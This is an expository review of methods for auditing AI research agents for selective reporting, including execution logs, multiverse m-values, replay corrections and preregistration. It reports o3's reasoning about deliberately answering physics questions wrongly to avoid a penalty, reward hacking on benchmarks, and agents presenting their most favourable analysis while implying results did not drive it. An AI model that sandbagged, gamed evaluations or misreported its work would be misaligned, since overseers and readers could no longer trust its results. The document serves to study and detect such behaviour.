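An operator can run an agent ten times, submit only the run with the best result, and hand over an accurate log of that run that passes every step of the audit. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may fail when the misuse never appears in the logs. The model provider's account records might show how many sessions the operator started, but not whether they concerned the same question, and the operator could have used another provider for the other runs.

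Some work done during a session can also be missing from the log. An agent might start a job on another computer and record only that it finished, or a person might run a few regressions by hand and put the preferred one in the prompt. An auditor can look for signs of this, such as a prompt that specifies an odd subgroup without giving a reason. An odd choice is a reason to question the researchers, but it does not prove that they made it after seeing the results.

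### Reading an agent's reasoning

Logs often include the model's reasoning about what to do next. Kirgis and colleagues consider this text especially important because an intention can appear there before the agent acts on it. In one test they cite, o3's reasoning included the option of giving wrong answers to physics questions to avoid an expected penalty for doing too well. In some cases it then answered honestly, so its answers alone would not have revealed the idea.

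A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating. If the log contains no such plan, that is only weak evidence of honesty, because the log may include only a summary of the reasoning, and a model can learn during training to cheat without writing about it.

Often there may be no bad motive to find. An auditor who searched the log for words like "cheat" or "significant" would have missed the pro-immigration agent's reasonable objection to its first estimate. Auditors can learn more by comparing how the agent treated welcome and unwelcome results, for instance by checking whether it looked for confounding only after the unwelcome ones. A single log may contain too few such decisions to establish a pattern.

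Auditors can also record the effect of an action separately from its motive. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) does this for 3,810 runs that passed their tests. It classes a pass as "unearned" if the agent did not properly solve the task, but as reward hacking only if the log shows a specific way around the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. The log need not show a knowing choice if the act is deceptive in itself. For a research report, it is usually enough to establish that a result is unearned, because such a result will mislead readers whatever the agent intended.

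Auditors need to agree on what counts as reward hacking before they compare rates. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ on whether to count a failed attempt to exploit a loophole, and on whether to count an honest solution if the agent first tried an exploit and gave it up.

### Whether journals should require logs

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper and audit both. Their experiment supports this, since the auditor did no better than chance without the logs and code. The harness produces most of the log anyway, so keeping it takes little work if researchers plan for it from the start.

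Some journals already ask for part of the record. According to AlfredScholar, a vendor's blog, the medical publisher JMIR asks authors to keep their full prompts, responses and transcripts, which reviewers can request. Editage's *2026 Lancet AI Guidelines*, from a company that sells services to authors, reports that *The Lancet* asks for prompts in the manuscript where applicable. Prompts alone would not help much in detecting selective reporting. A reviewer who read only the think-tank prompt, for example, would not have learned that the agent tried six survey questions.

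Kirgis and colleagues accept that having the best models read very long logs several times can be expensive, but argue that it is still cheaper than running more evaluations. For a journal, the larger burden may be having people check the flags. In the example with 1,000 reports, they would have to look into 348, most of which would be sound.

Privacy is harder to deal with because a log contains whatever the agent printed, which in a medical study could include patients' records. Removing the records protects the patients but may remove what an auditor needs to check a result. Companies may also refuse to reveal their prompts or the design of their agents. Publishing logs of benchmark runs could put the answers into later models' training data.

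Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators restricted access, so that outsiders can check the work without the logs becoming public. Authors would still have to trust the evaluators with confidential material. A journal could reduce the burden by having authors deposit their logs with their paper, and opening them only for a random sample of papers or after a complaint. Authors would have to keep honest logs without knowing whether anyone would read them, and the journal would pay for far fewer audits.

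## Rerunning the agent to see how its result was selected

Besides reading the execution log, an auditor can run many more analyses on the same data to see what other analysts would have found. The auditor can also reset the agent and run it on altered data to see whether it still chooses the same analysis. Researchers published a method of each kind in 2026.

### Running every reasonable analysis

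In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, the researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the combinations and reports all the results instead of just one. Three outcomes, four sets of control variables, two samples and two types of model would give 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 specifications. The specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described in 2020, plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Readers can see how far the specifications agree and which choices move the estimate.

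One researcher or team normally draws up the list of specifications. This takes a lot of work and, as Miao and colleagues point out, captures only that analyst's idea of a sound analysis. The choice of list could decide the result on the immigration data, where specifications that used the stock of immigrants had far lower odds of a positive estimate than the rest (an odds ratio of 0.11). A researcher who listed 48 specifications with stock measures and none with flow measures would probably get a curve that looked robustly negative, and the number of specifications would make it more persuasive than a single regression. Bertran and colleagues call this a persistent difficulty because researchers can adjust their definition of a "reasonable" specification after seeing the results.

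### The m-value

Miao and colleagues have agents produce the list, then use it to judge a reported result. Their m-value, short for "multiverse value", measures how far out the result lies among the plausible analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of L and H.

L is the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, and H is the share at or above it. The result can be an estimate or a z-statistic. If 20 of 1,000 analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one, H is 0.02, L is about 0.98, and m is twice H, or 0.04. The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values, since a result can be extreme in either direction.

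A p-value measures how unusual a result would be if the same analysis were run on many datasets, while an m-value measures how unusual it would be if many analyses were run on the same data. If both are tiny, the result is unlikely to be sampling luck under that analysis, but few other analyses would have produced it.

An analysis picked at random from the reference set is equally likely to have an m-value anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of random picks would fall below 0.05. Searching makes low values more common. If an analyst draws k specifications at random from the set and reports the highest result, on average 1/(k + 1) of the set will lie above it. The m-value is then around 2/(k + 1), or 0.29 for a search of six specifications and 0.02 for a search of a hundred. The m-value can therefore detect a long search for an extreme result but will usually miss a short one.

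### Sampling the analyses with agents

Miao and colleagues build the reference set with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap, in which agents resample analyses much as a statistical bootstrap resamples data to estimate uncertainty. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one, and several agents work independently with each persona. The procedure collects every specification the agents fit, not only the ones they choose to report. Each specification then goes through the same correction and review as a final report, and only those without a major methodological error stay in the set.

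For the immigration question, the researchers used 20 agents each with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral views, at a total cost of about $100. Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed review. About 71% of these gave a negative estimate, but the middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents, since the middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

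Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported on this question. If these had been typical draws from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

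That is a possible explanation, but the comparison was not quite fair to the teams. The agents' specifications had to pass a review, and an agent repaired faulty standard errors. The paper describes no such step for the human specifications. A team that ignored the similarity between people in the same country would get standard errors that are too small and a z-statistic too far from zero. Its result could then land in the extreme 5% because of an error instead of selection. One human result had a z-statistic of −12.2, which looks more like such an error than a lucky choice of control variables.

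About a fifth of the human specifications also used a type of model that no agent had tried. The paper's significance tests treat all 897 specifications as independent, but each team reported about 21 of them on average. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 13.5% amounts to about 121 specifications, and a few teams with unusual methods could account for most of them.

### Unusual results and wrong ones

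The m-value depends on who samples the analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of adding an extremely anti-immigration persona, which would shift the reference set towards negative estimates. A negative result that had looked extreme could then become ordinary, although neither the data nor the result had changed. The existing set is already asymmetric, since a positive result with a z-statistic of 3 falls in the extreme 5%, while a negative one with a z-statistic of −5 does not.

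Miao and colleagues tested how much the choice of agent matters by rebuilding the set with Codex running GPT-5.4. The two sets gave nearly the same ranking of the human results (a rank correlation of 0.93) and agreed on 93% of the decisions about whether an m-value was below 0.05. The rank correlation is better evidence than the 93% agreement, because two sets that each flagged 13.5% of the results at random would agree on about 77%. But both sets of agents had the same personas and instructions, so the test shows little about what would happen if someone else wrote them. Bertran and colleagues also warn that language models may share blind spots from their training and may not try the same analyses as people would.

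An unusual analysis may also be the right one. Suppose that doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients. Most simple analyses of hospital records will find that patients who took the drug died more often. An analyst who properly adjusts for the severity of illness might find that the drug helps, but this result would get a much smaller m-value than the common, wrong one. A small m-value is therefore a reason to find out what makes the analysis different, which is often possible. On the immigration data, a statistical model could predict fairly well from the analytic choices alone whether the estimate was positive. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time.

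Bertran and colleagues tried a narrower version that avoids some of these problems. They gave agents the specification that one human team had published in the football study and let them fill in the details it left open, or depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the undocumented choices had made little difference. This is a useful check on a published paper because the paper already determines most of what counts as a reasonable analysis, but it can't show whether the team chose its main specification because of the result.

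### The replay correction

Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent with the same prompt on different data. If the agent would choose the same analysis whatever the data, the reported p-value needs no correction. If it chooses that analysis more often when the p-value is small, the reported p-value overstates the evidence, and the difference in frequency determines by how much.

The auditor draws random subsamples of the data and runs each one through the program that the agent wrote for its chosen analysis. A subsample is favourable to the analysis if its p-value is at or below the reported one, and unfavourable otherwise. The auditor then resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with a subsample in place of the full data. The auditor repeats this for many subsamples in each group and counts how often the agent picks the original analysis again.

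Let p be the reported p-value, a the share of favourable replays in which the agent picks the same analysis, and b the corresponding share of unfavourable replays. The corrected p-value is

p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

Suppose that the reported p-value is 0.03 and that the agent picks the analysis again in 60% of favourable and 30% of unfavourable replays. Imagine 10,000 datasets in which there is no effect. The analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or less in 300 of them, and the agent would report it in 60% of those, which is 180. It would also report the analysis in 30% of the other 9,700, which is 2,910. Altogether, readers would see this analysis 3,090 times, and 180 of those reports would have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is therefore

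180 ÷ 3,090 ≈ 0.058.

The result is no longer significant at the 5% level. The corrected p-value divided by the reported one is the selection multiplier. Here it is 1.94, because the agent chooses the analysis 60% of the time when its p-value is favourable and 30.9% of the time overall. An agent that ignores the results when choosing an analysis has a multiplier of 1. If the agent picks the analysis only in favourable replays, the corrected p-value is 1, because the agent would never have reported the analysis with a worse p-value.

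The example needs a fair number of replays, because if the 60% and 30% came from only 50 replays in each group, the corrected p-value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.037 and 0.091. Sorting the subsamples takes much less time. When there is no effect, only about one subsample in 33 has a p-value of 0.03 or less, so finding 50 of them takes about 1,700 runs of the program, but each run is a regression that takes moments. In some of the experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its program took to run.

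### Making the replays realistic

An agent can react to anything in its files, so the altered data have to look real. The ordinary bootstrap draws people from the data with replacement, so some appear twice, and an agent might notice the duplicates and investigate them. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore draw subsamples without replacement. In early trials, agents also noticed that the number of participants did not match the documentation, and spent part of their run trying to explain the mismatch. From then on, the researchers updated the documentation for every subsample.

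Two runs may also describe the same analysis in different words or code. When a replay finishes, the agent has to state its statistical model and the hypothesis it tested before it sees the description of the original analysis, because it might otherwise copy that description. It then judges whether the two analyses are the same apart from names and notation.

### How the correction performed in simulations

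Gunsilius and colleagues began with a case where they knew the right answer. They replaced the agent with the greedy rule from the earlier arithmetic, which reports the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time. The replay correction led to the same conclusion as the exact correction in 96.2% of 400 datasets with 25 replays per group, and in 99.8% with 1,000.

They then applied the correction to GPT-6-Luna's reports on the simulated employment trials and the three published experiments. The table counts a corrected result as significant only if the upper 95% confidence limit of the corrected p-value is below 0.05, so that a few lucky replays can't make a result count as significant.

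| Data | Replays per dataset | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment trials, no effect | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Employment trials, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three published experiments, no effect | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Employment trials, effect of 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Employment trials, effect of 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% |

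When there is no effect, about 5% of results should be significant, so the correction worked as intended. However, the 5.1% is only five results out of 99, and that count is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

Some of the method's success also came from treating a result as not significant when it could not estimate a correction. The agent picked its original analysis again in only 10.1% of favourable replays and 0.3% of unfavourable ones. For 19 of the 99 datasets, it never did so in either group, so the method could not estimate a correction. Its caution was right, but for those datasets the replays showed only that the agent's choice was hard to repeat. Where the agent did repeat its choice in both groups, the median correction with 640 replays multiplied the p-value by 19, enough to turn 0.01 into 0.19.

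The correction missed many real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 points, the correction kept about half of the agent's findings, while a test of employment planned in advance would have detected the effect 78.8% of the time. Part of the loss came from the agent's choice of analysis, since its analysis programs detected an effect in only 67.9% of fresh datasets on average. The rest came from the correction and the limited number of replays. With a larger effect, the gap between the corrected result and the planned test shrank to about 11 percentage points.

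### The immigration brief

The correction made less difference to the run for the pro-immigration think tank, in which GPT-6-Luna had picked the clearest of six negative estimates (p = 0.0123). Gunsilius and colleagues drew subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries, keeping all the respondents from each selected country, and replayed the agent 500 times in each group.

The agent picked the same analysis in 79 favourable replays (15.8%) and 32 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The multiplier was 2.42 and the corrected p-value was 0.0299, with an upper confidence limit below 0.05. The selection was too weak to explain away the result, but it was real, so the agent's assurance that results were not driving its look at the other outcomes was a poor guide to what it would do with different data.

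A significant corrected p-value does not show that immigration reduces support for welfare. Countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways, and the correction accounts only for the choice of analysis.

### The minimum-wage study

In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that New Jersey's increase had raised employment by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Its regression left out managers and controlled for restaurant chain. Card and Krueger's main regression, which included managers and used fewer restaurants, gave an increase of 2.30 workers (p = 0.055). The agent had found a defensible variant with a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold.

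Gunsilius and colleagues replayed the agent on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants. The agent picked its original analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, giving a multiplier of 1.72. The corrected p-value was 0.043, with an upper confidence limit of 0.052, so the result narrowly failed the test. The difference between 0.043 and 0.052 is too small to justify changing one's mind about minimum wages. The replays are more useful for showing that the agent's selection had made the evidence look moderately stronger than it was.

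Two stronger OpenAI models had similar multipliers, 1.79 for GPT-6.1-Terra and 1.98 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which nearly always declined to lead with the most compelling finding, had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on this task.

Reading the analyses would not have revealed the difference between these models and Claude. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses in the replays methodologically sound.

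### What the correction assumes

The method treats the data as independent units drawn from the same population. The unit is a restaurant in the minimum-wage data and a country in the immigration data, because people in the same country resemble one another. The method does not suit time series or spatial data, where each observation depends on its neighbours. Treating countries as independent is also doubtful, since Norway and Sweden, for example, are closely related.

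The correction also requires the multiplier for the subsamples to be at least as large as the multiplier for the full data. Otherwise, it will be too weak. This requirement could fail if a pattern in the full data influences the agent's choices but disappears in the noise of a subsample. For example, an agent might see a clear effect on employment among 2,000 participants and decide to look into working hours, but miss the effect among 200 and choose its outcome for some other reason. Running more replays does not help, because it only measures the agent's behaviour on small samples more precisely.

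The immigration run gives some reason for concern. The agent produced the same main analysis in 13 of 20 runs (65%) on the full data and only 15.8% of the time on subsamples in which that analysis looked at least as good. The method allows these rates to differ as long as the multiplier carries over, but the replays do not show whether it does. An auditor could get some evidence by repeating the exercise with subsamples of several sizes and checking whether the multiplier changes.

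Small subsamples have an advantage, though. The original data are special, because they led the agent to pick this analysis, and subsamples inherit some of whatever made it attractive. Gunsilius and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If m of n units are in each subsample and the agent picks the analysis with probability r, this inheritance can change the average probability of picking it on a subsample by no more than

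√[(m ÷ 2n) × ln(1/r)].

When subsamples of 200 are drawn from 2,000 people and the agent picks an analysis 10% of the time, the limit is 34 percentage points. That is far too loose to be reassuring, so the simulations are better evidence that the method works at these sample sizes.

The agent must also pick the analysis often enough that the difference between the groups can be measured. A request to "find me something interesting" might lead to a different analysis every time, which would make the correction impossible or very imprecise.

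Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the program calculates the p-value correctly, and that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and recognises when two analyses match. They call this assumption "Trust your agent". It is a problem for an auditor, who may be checking the work because the agent is not trustworthy. The auditor can reduce the problem by inspecting the program and having another model judge the matches, as the researchers did for the minimum-wage data. But if the program uses the wrong sample, or its standard errors would be wrong even for a planned analysis, the corrected p-value will be wrong too.

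Finally, the operator must not have adapted the prompt to the data or the results, because rerunning the agent can repeat only the agent's part of the selection.

### Why the agent's own correction is not enough

Replaying an agent can still be useful when it has corrected its p-values, as agents often do without being asked. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The Holm correction, which agents also use, does the same to the smallest p-value and adjusts the others less. Either method keeps the chance of any false positive on the list of tests to 5% if the list is complete and fixed before anyone sees the data.

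An agent's list meets neither condition, because it includes only the tests the agent happened to run, and the agent would have run others on different data. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied the Holm correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues replayed the agent on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the replays ended with an analysis that was not among the original 26. The replays produced 129 distinct analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for only 38 of them would raise 0.027 to the maximum of 1. The agent's list was therefore too short for its correction to guarantee anything, even though that correction was enough to eliminate the finding. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

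Even with a complete list of analyses, Bonferroni limits false positives across everything the agent might report, while the replay correction applies to the particular analysis the reader sees. Suppose an agent chooses between two analyses, A and B, and reports B only when its p-value is 0.01 or less. If B's p-value is 0.01, Bonferroni doubles it to 0.02, which is still significant. But the agent never reports B with a p-value above 0.01, so a reader who sees B learns nothing from its p-value being that low, and the replay correction raises it to 1. The agent reports A almost regardless of the data, so doubling A's p-value is stricter than necessary.

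The agents' corrections also made them miss real effects. GPT-6.1-Sol had reported the same analysis on 49 simulated datasets with a moderate real effect. The effect remained significant in 30 of these datasets with the agent's own corrections, and in 39 with a correction for how the agent selected that analysis. The nine additional effects had original p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, too high to remain significant after a correction for 18 tests.

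An agent's count of its tests is still worth reading, since it warns the reader that a search took place.

### When the two methods disagree

The think-tank run shows how an ordinary result can come from selection. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated its m-value from 811 analyses by 60 pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents. About 12% of these analyses had a z-statistic at least as negative as the reported one, giving an m-value of 0.23. By that measure the result was not unusual, although the replays had found clear selection. If the agent had drawn six of the 811 analyses at random and reported the most negative, on average about 14% of the set would have been at least as negative. Choosing among six analyses is therefore enough to distort a p-value without producing an unusual estimate.

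An agent can also have a small m-value but a multiplier close to 1. Suppose it is instructed to measure immigration only by annual arrivals from outside Europe. Its multiplier will be close to 1 because it will use that measure whatever the data look like, and its p-value will need no correction. Its m-value will be small if few other analysts would use that measure and it gives an unusual estimate. Whether this is a problem depends on why the operator gave the instruction. The operator may have a good scientific reason, or may have tried several measures and written the prompt around the one that gave the best result. Replaying the agent can't distinguish these cases, because every replay uses the same prompt. The m-value can't either, but readers can at least see from it that the choice was unusual.

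The methods an auditor can use will often depend on what they have access to. Calculating an m-value requires the data, the reported result and any capable agent, so it also works for analyses by people. One reference set can be used for every claim about the same question. A replay requires the original model, harness, prompt and files, and a company may have withdrawn the model by the time someone questions the result. It also needs many more runs, 1,000 for the immigration brief and 3,000 for the minimum-wage study. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 for a run of a hundred models. At that price, 1,000 replays would cost about $1,700, though a run with six regressions should be cheaper. That is a lot to spend on a routine check, but not on checking a result that a government is about to act on.

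## Fixing the analysis before the results are seen

Rerunning an agent can show how much its choice of analysis depended on the results. Researchers can avoid much of this dependence through preregistration, which means filing the hypothesis and analysis plan in a dated public register before they see the results. Medical researchers mostly use ClinicalTrials.gov, and social scientists use OSF Registries or AsPredicted.

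In a registered report, researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before collecting or analysing the data, and reviewers judge the question and the plan. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers do what they proposed. The researchers then have much less to gain from a significant result.

Preregistration also helps detect selective reporting, because anyone can compare the plan with the report. If the think tank had registered all six welfare questions, a reader of the brief would have noticed that five were missing, without the log or access to the agent.

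### Evidence from human research

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The gap does not show that half of the ordinary findings are false. Researchers chose their own format, and they may choose a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, for instance to repeat a disputed experiment. The ordinary literature may also lack negative results because nobody published them rather than because researchers p-hacked. Registered reports address both problems, so the comparison cannot separate them. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible part of the explanation.

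Preregistration without the promise of publication may achieve much less. According to the encyclopedia article *Registered report*, preregistered studies have about the same share of positive results as other studies, and similar effect sizes. A plan has little effect if it is vague or nobody compares it with the paper.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked reported outcomes against planned ones for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works, and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new. At least one discrepancy appeared in 58 of the 67 trials, even though *COMPare* counted any openly declared change as correct.

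These discrepancies do not prove that the authors chose outcomes based on their results, since some may have saved an outcome for a second paper or run out of space. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge the authors' motives, but they cite a review in which eight earlier studies had examined statistical significance and found that outcome switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. Goldacre and colleagues had to rely on the register entry for 38 of the 67 trials because no protocol from before the trial was publicly available.

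They also found that detecting problems did not lead journals to correct them. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

### Plans written by agents

Checking one trial took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours. An agent can make a first comparison much faster. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a reviewing agent made one for each of five studies. The research agents had to save their plans before running the planned experiments.

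One of the studies was about how to choose training points for a model that maps small wetlands. The first draft's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Comparing the draft with the plan exposed the omission, and the agent added the missing conditions.

The project's author, Ko Fujimura, had also preregistered the series of studies, promising to report five runs and exclude an earlier pilot. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura changed the plan to count the pilot as the first of the five and cancelled the last run. The paper reports this as a deviation. It may be harmless, since the pilot used the same system, but readers can judge that only because the original plan is dated.

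### How an agent can defeat a register

The date on a plan proves that someone filed it by a certain time, but not that the agent hadn't already seen the data. Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet, as in a trial that has not recruited anyone, whereas agents mostly analyse data that are already on the computer. An agent could fit a hundred specifications for less than two dollars, register a plan for the best one, and run that specification again. The report would match the plan exactly, but the p-value would be as misleading as if no plan had been registered.

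This can happen without any intent to cheat. Nearly all the agents in the minimum-wage experiment started by inspecting the data, and an agent asked to write a plan may well do the same unless something prevents it.

An agent that has never opened the data file may still know what is in it because, like some agents in the football study, it may remember published results from its training. It could then plan an analysis that is already known to work, and its log would still show that it wrote the plan before opening the data. Human experts have the same problem with famous datasets, but a language model has probably read about many more of them.

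The operator can also register many plans and publish only one. Suppose an agent writes 20 plans, each for a different outcome, and the operator registers them privately, runs them all and publishes the one that worked. If there is no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is again 64%. This used to be impractical because a detailed plan takes a person hours or days to write, but an agent can write all 20 in an afternoon.

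### Registers, sealed data and frozen code

If a register keeps every plan and eventually publishes it, readers can see when someone has filed several for the same dataset. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that OSF makes plans public after an embargo. Blocking near-duplicates will probably work less well against agents, which can easily reword a plan. Publishing the plans is more useful, because a reader who finds 20 for one dataset can require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. An operator could still avoid detection by filing plans under several names or in several registers.

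The data holder can prevent an agent from seeing the data before planning its analysis by releasing them only after the plan is on file. Until then, the agent can write and debug its program using a description of the variables and a shuffled copy of the data. Withholding is impossible for data that anyone can download, and it does not remove what a model learned in training. Renaming variables helps a little with this prior knowledge, but data collected after the model's training ended are safer.

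The analysis script can serve as the plan, since a finished script leaves almost no choices open. If the harness stores a hash of the script and runs that exact version on the real data, the agent cannot change the analysis afterwards without detection.

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for brain imaging. An agent turns a research question into a plan with fixed fields, including the outcome, the groups to compare, the expected direction, the control variables and the datasets. The system locks and hashes the plan before it reads any outcome data. An ordinary program then runs the analysis, and the agent only writes up the results. The program discards any number in the write-up that does not match its own output.

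A claim must then pass fixed checks, one of which corrects for the number of tests. The system uses the largest of three counts: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its log and the tests the program ran. An agent that declares one test but has 40 in its log therefore needs a p-value of 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125 or less for a single brain measure. If the history of the search is unknown, the system withholds the claim.

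Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims with planted flaws, such as a comparison of patients with healthy people in which the two groups had mostly been scanned at different sites. The system accepted 0% to 3% of these claims, depending on how strict its settings were. Four other methods, two of which used AI reviewers, accepted 23% to 38%.

All the methods judged claims with the same fixed plans, so those numbers do not measure the benefit of fixing the plan. Nearly all the advantage came from the check for differences between sites and scanners. Without that check, the strictest version would have accepted 24% of the flawed claims. Removing the correction for the number of tests made no difference, because other checks rejected the same claims. On 46 real claims, the strictest version accepted 48% of the claims supported by the literature and 13% of the unsupported ones, the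 same rates as a panel of AI reviewers. The system is a good example of how to keep an agent to its plan, but nobody has measured how much selective reporting this prevents.

### What a plan for an agent has to fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that a researcher can adjust until the desired result appears. The paper covers experiments that study agents as subjects, for example to find out how they negotiate or whether they share human biases, but many of the choices also matter when an agent does the analysis.

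| Group of choices | Examples when agents are the subjects | Counterpart when an agent does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (5 choices) | Model, version, settings, computing budget | The same, if the agent makes decisions during the analysis |
| Set-up (5) | Memory, tools, number of agents | The same, including what the agent remembers from earlier runs |
| Prompt (5) | Wording, examples, order of instructions | The same, since an operator may have rewritten the prompt after seeing results |
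| Experimental design (3) | Tasks, test items, number of repeats | Datasets, samples, number of runs |
| Handling of responses (4) | Refusals, unreadable answers, retries | Crashed runs, reruns |
| Analysis (6) | Outcome, statistical test, exclusions | The same |
| Reporting (3) | Omitted models, undisclosed pilots | The same, but a log may reveal them |

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, five questions and several versions of the procedure gave 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from the opposite of anchoring to effects much larger than those usually found in people. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between the models, but a researcher who reported only three of the models could have presented almost any conclusion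 as general.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers are asked to state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for retries and exclusions, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. When people do the piloting, readers have to take their word for that last number. When a research agent does it, an auditor can check the number against the agent's logs, if the operator hands over the logs of all earlier sessions.

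If the analysis script is frozen, the choice of model and prompt matters mainly while the agent is writing the plan, because a regression gives the same result whichever model runs it. The choice matters throughout if the agent makes decisions during the analysis, or if a language model produces the data, for instance by sorting interview answers into categories.

The economists John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning doubted in 2023 that there is much point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits the search for a favorable result, and points out that researchers now routinely register reviews of existing studies, which are also cheap to redo. This is a good argument for some restraint, but it does not show that registration provides it, since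 an agent that can cheaply rerun an experiment can also run it before filing the plan.

### Waiting for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose a way around this problem for studies in which a language model labels or judges the data. Such studies are easy to p-hack. A researcher who wants to show that a diet programme works could have a model compare people's food diaries, then reword the prompt until the output shows that they ate less. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because the researcher can try every prompt before filing the plan.

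Researchers can prevent this by committing to run the study on a model that has not been released yet. They develop the procedure on current models, then register the exact prompt, the settings, the statistical test, the rules for unusable answers and the criteria for which future models qualify. They run the study on the first qualifying model released after that date. They cannot tune the prompt to this model, and a prompt that works because of one model's quirks often fails on another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of a set of human-written texts as AI-generated when it received them in batches of ten. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled none of them as AI-generated with the same prompt.

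That example comes from one of two tasks that Thomas and colleagues used to test the idea. In both, they knew there was no effect. The first was to detect AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The second was to judge which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days with no diet programme in between. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

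On the reviews, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, and on the diaries 32 of 44 (73%) did. The researchers also preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later and was the first model to qualify. Of the seven combinations that had worked on GPT 5.4, the model released just before the plan, six failed on Grok 4.20. The plan had not listed GPT 5.4 among the earlier models, but this hardly affects the result, since all five successful hacks would have failed with GPT 5.3 as the starting point.

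The baseline for these figures is how often any combination produced the false result, whether or not it had worked on an earlier model. On the reviews, the baseline was 12% (23 of 197 usable tests) and hacks carried over to the next model 26% of the time, so tuning kept some of its advantage. On the diaries, the baseline was 24% (44 of 184 usable tests) and hacks carried over 27% of the time, so tuning kept almost none.

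The diary result is still weaker evidence than it seems, because 53% is a low threshold. A model that tossed a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time. Statistical significance would require 59%, which only two of the 184 tests reached. Many of the "hacks" on this task may therefore have been luck, and lucky results would usually fail to repeat on any model. The researchers chose the low threshold to detect small shifts, but as a result they hardly tested p-hacking in the strict sense.

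The protection is also partial. When the researchers imitated an operator who picked the most promising combination, at least 60% of hacks still failed. An operator who files several plans would do better. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over and the chances are independent, filing five gives a 79% chance that at least one will work. The method therefore needs a register that keeps every plan.

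To check whether the safeguard also hid real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day was truly lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model confirmed an effect about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect strength, although that does not rule out a small loss in detection.

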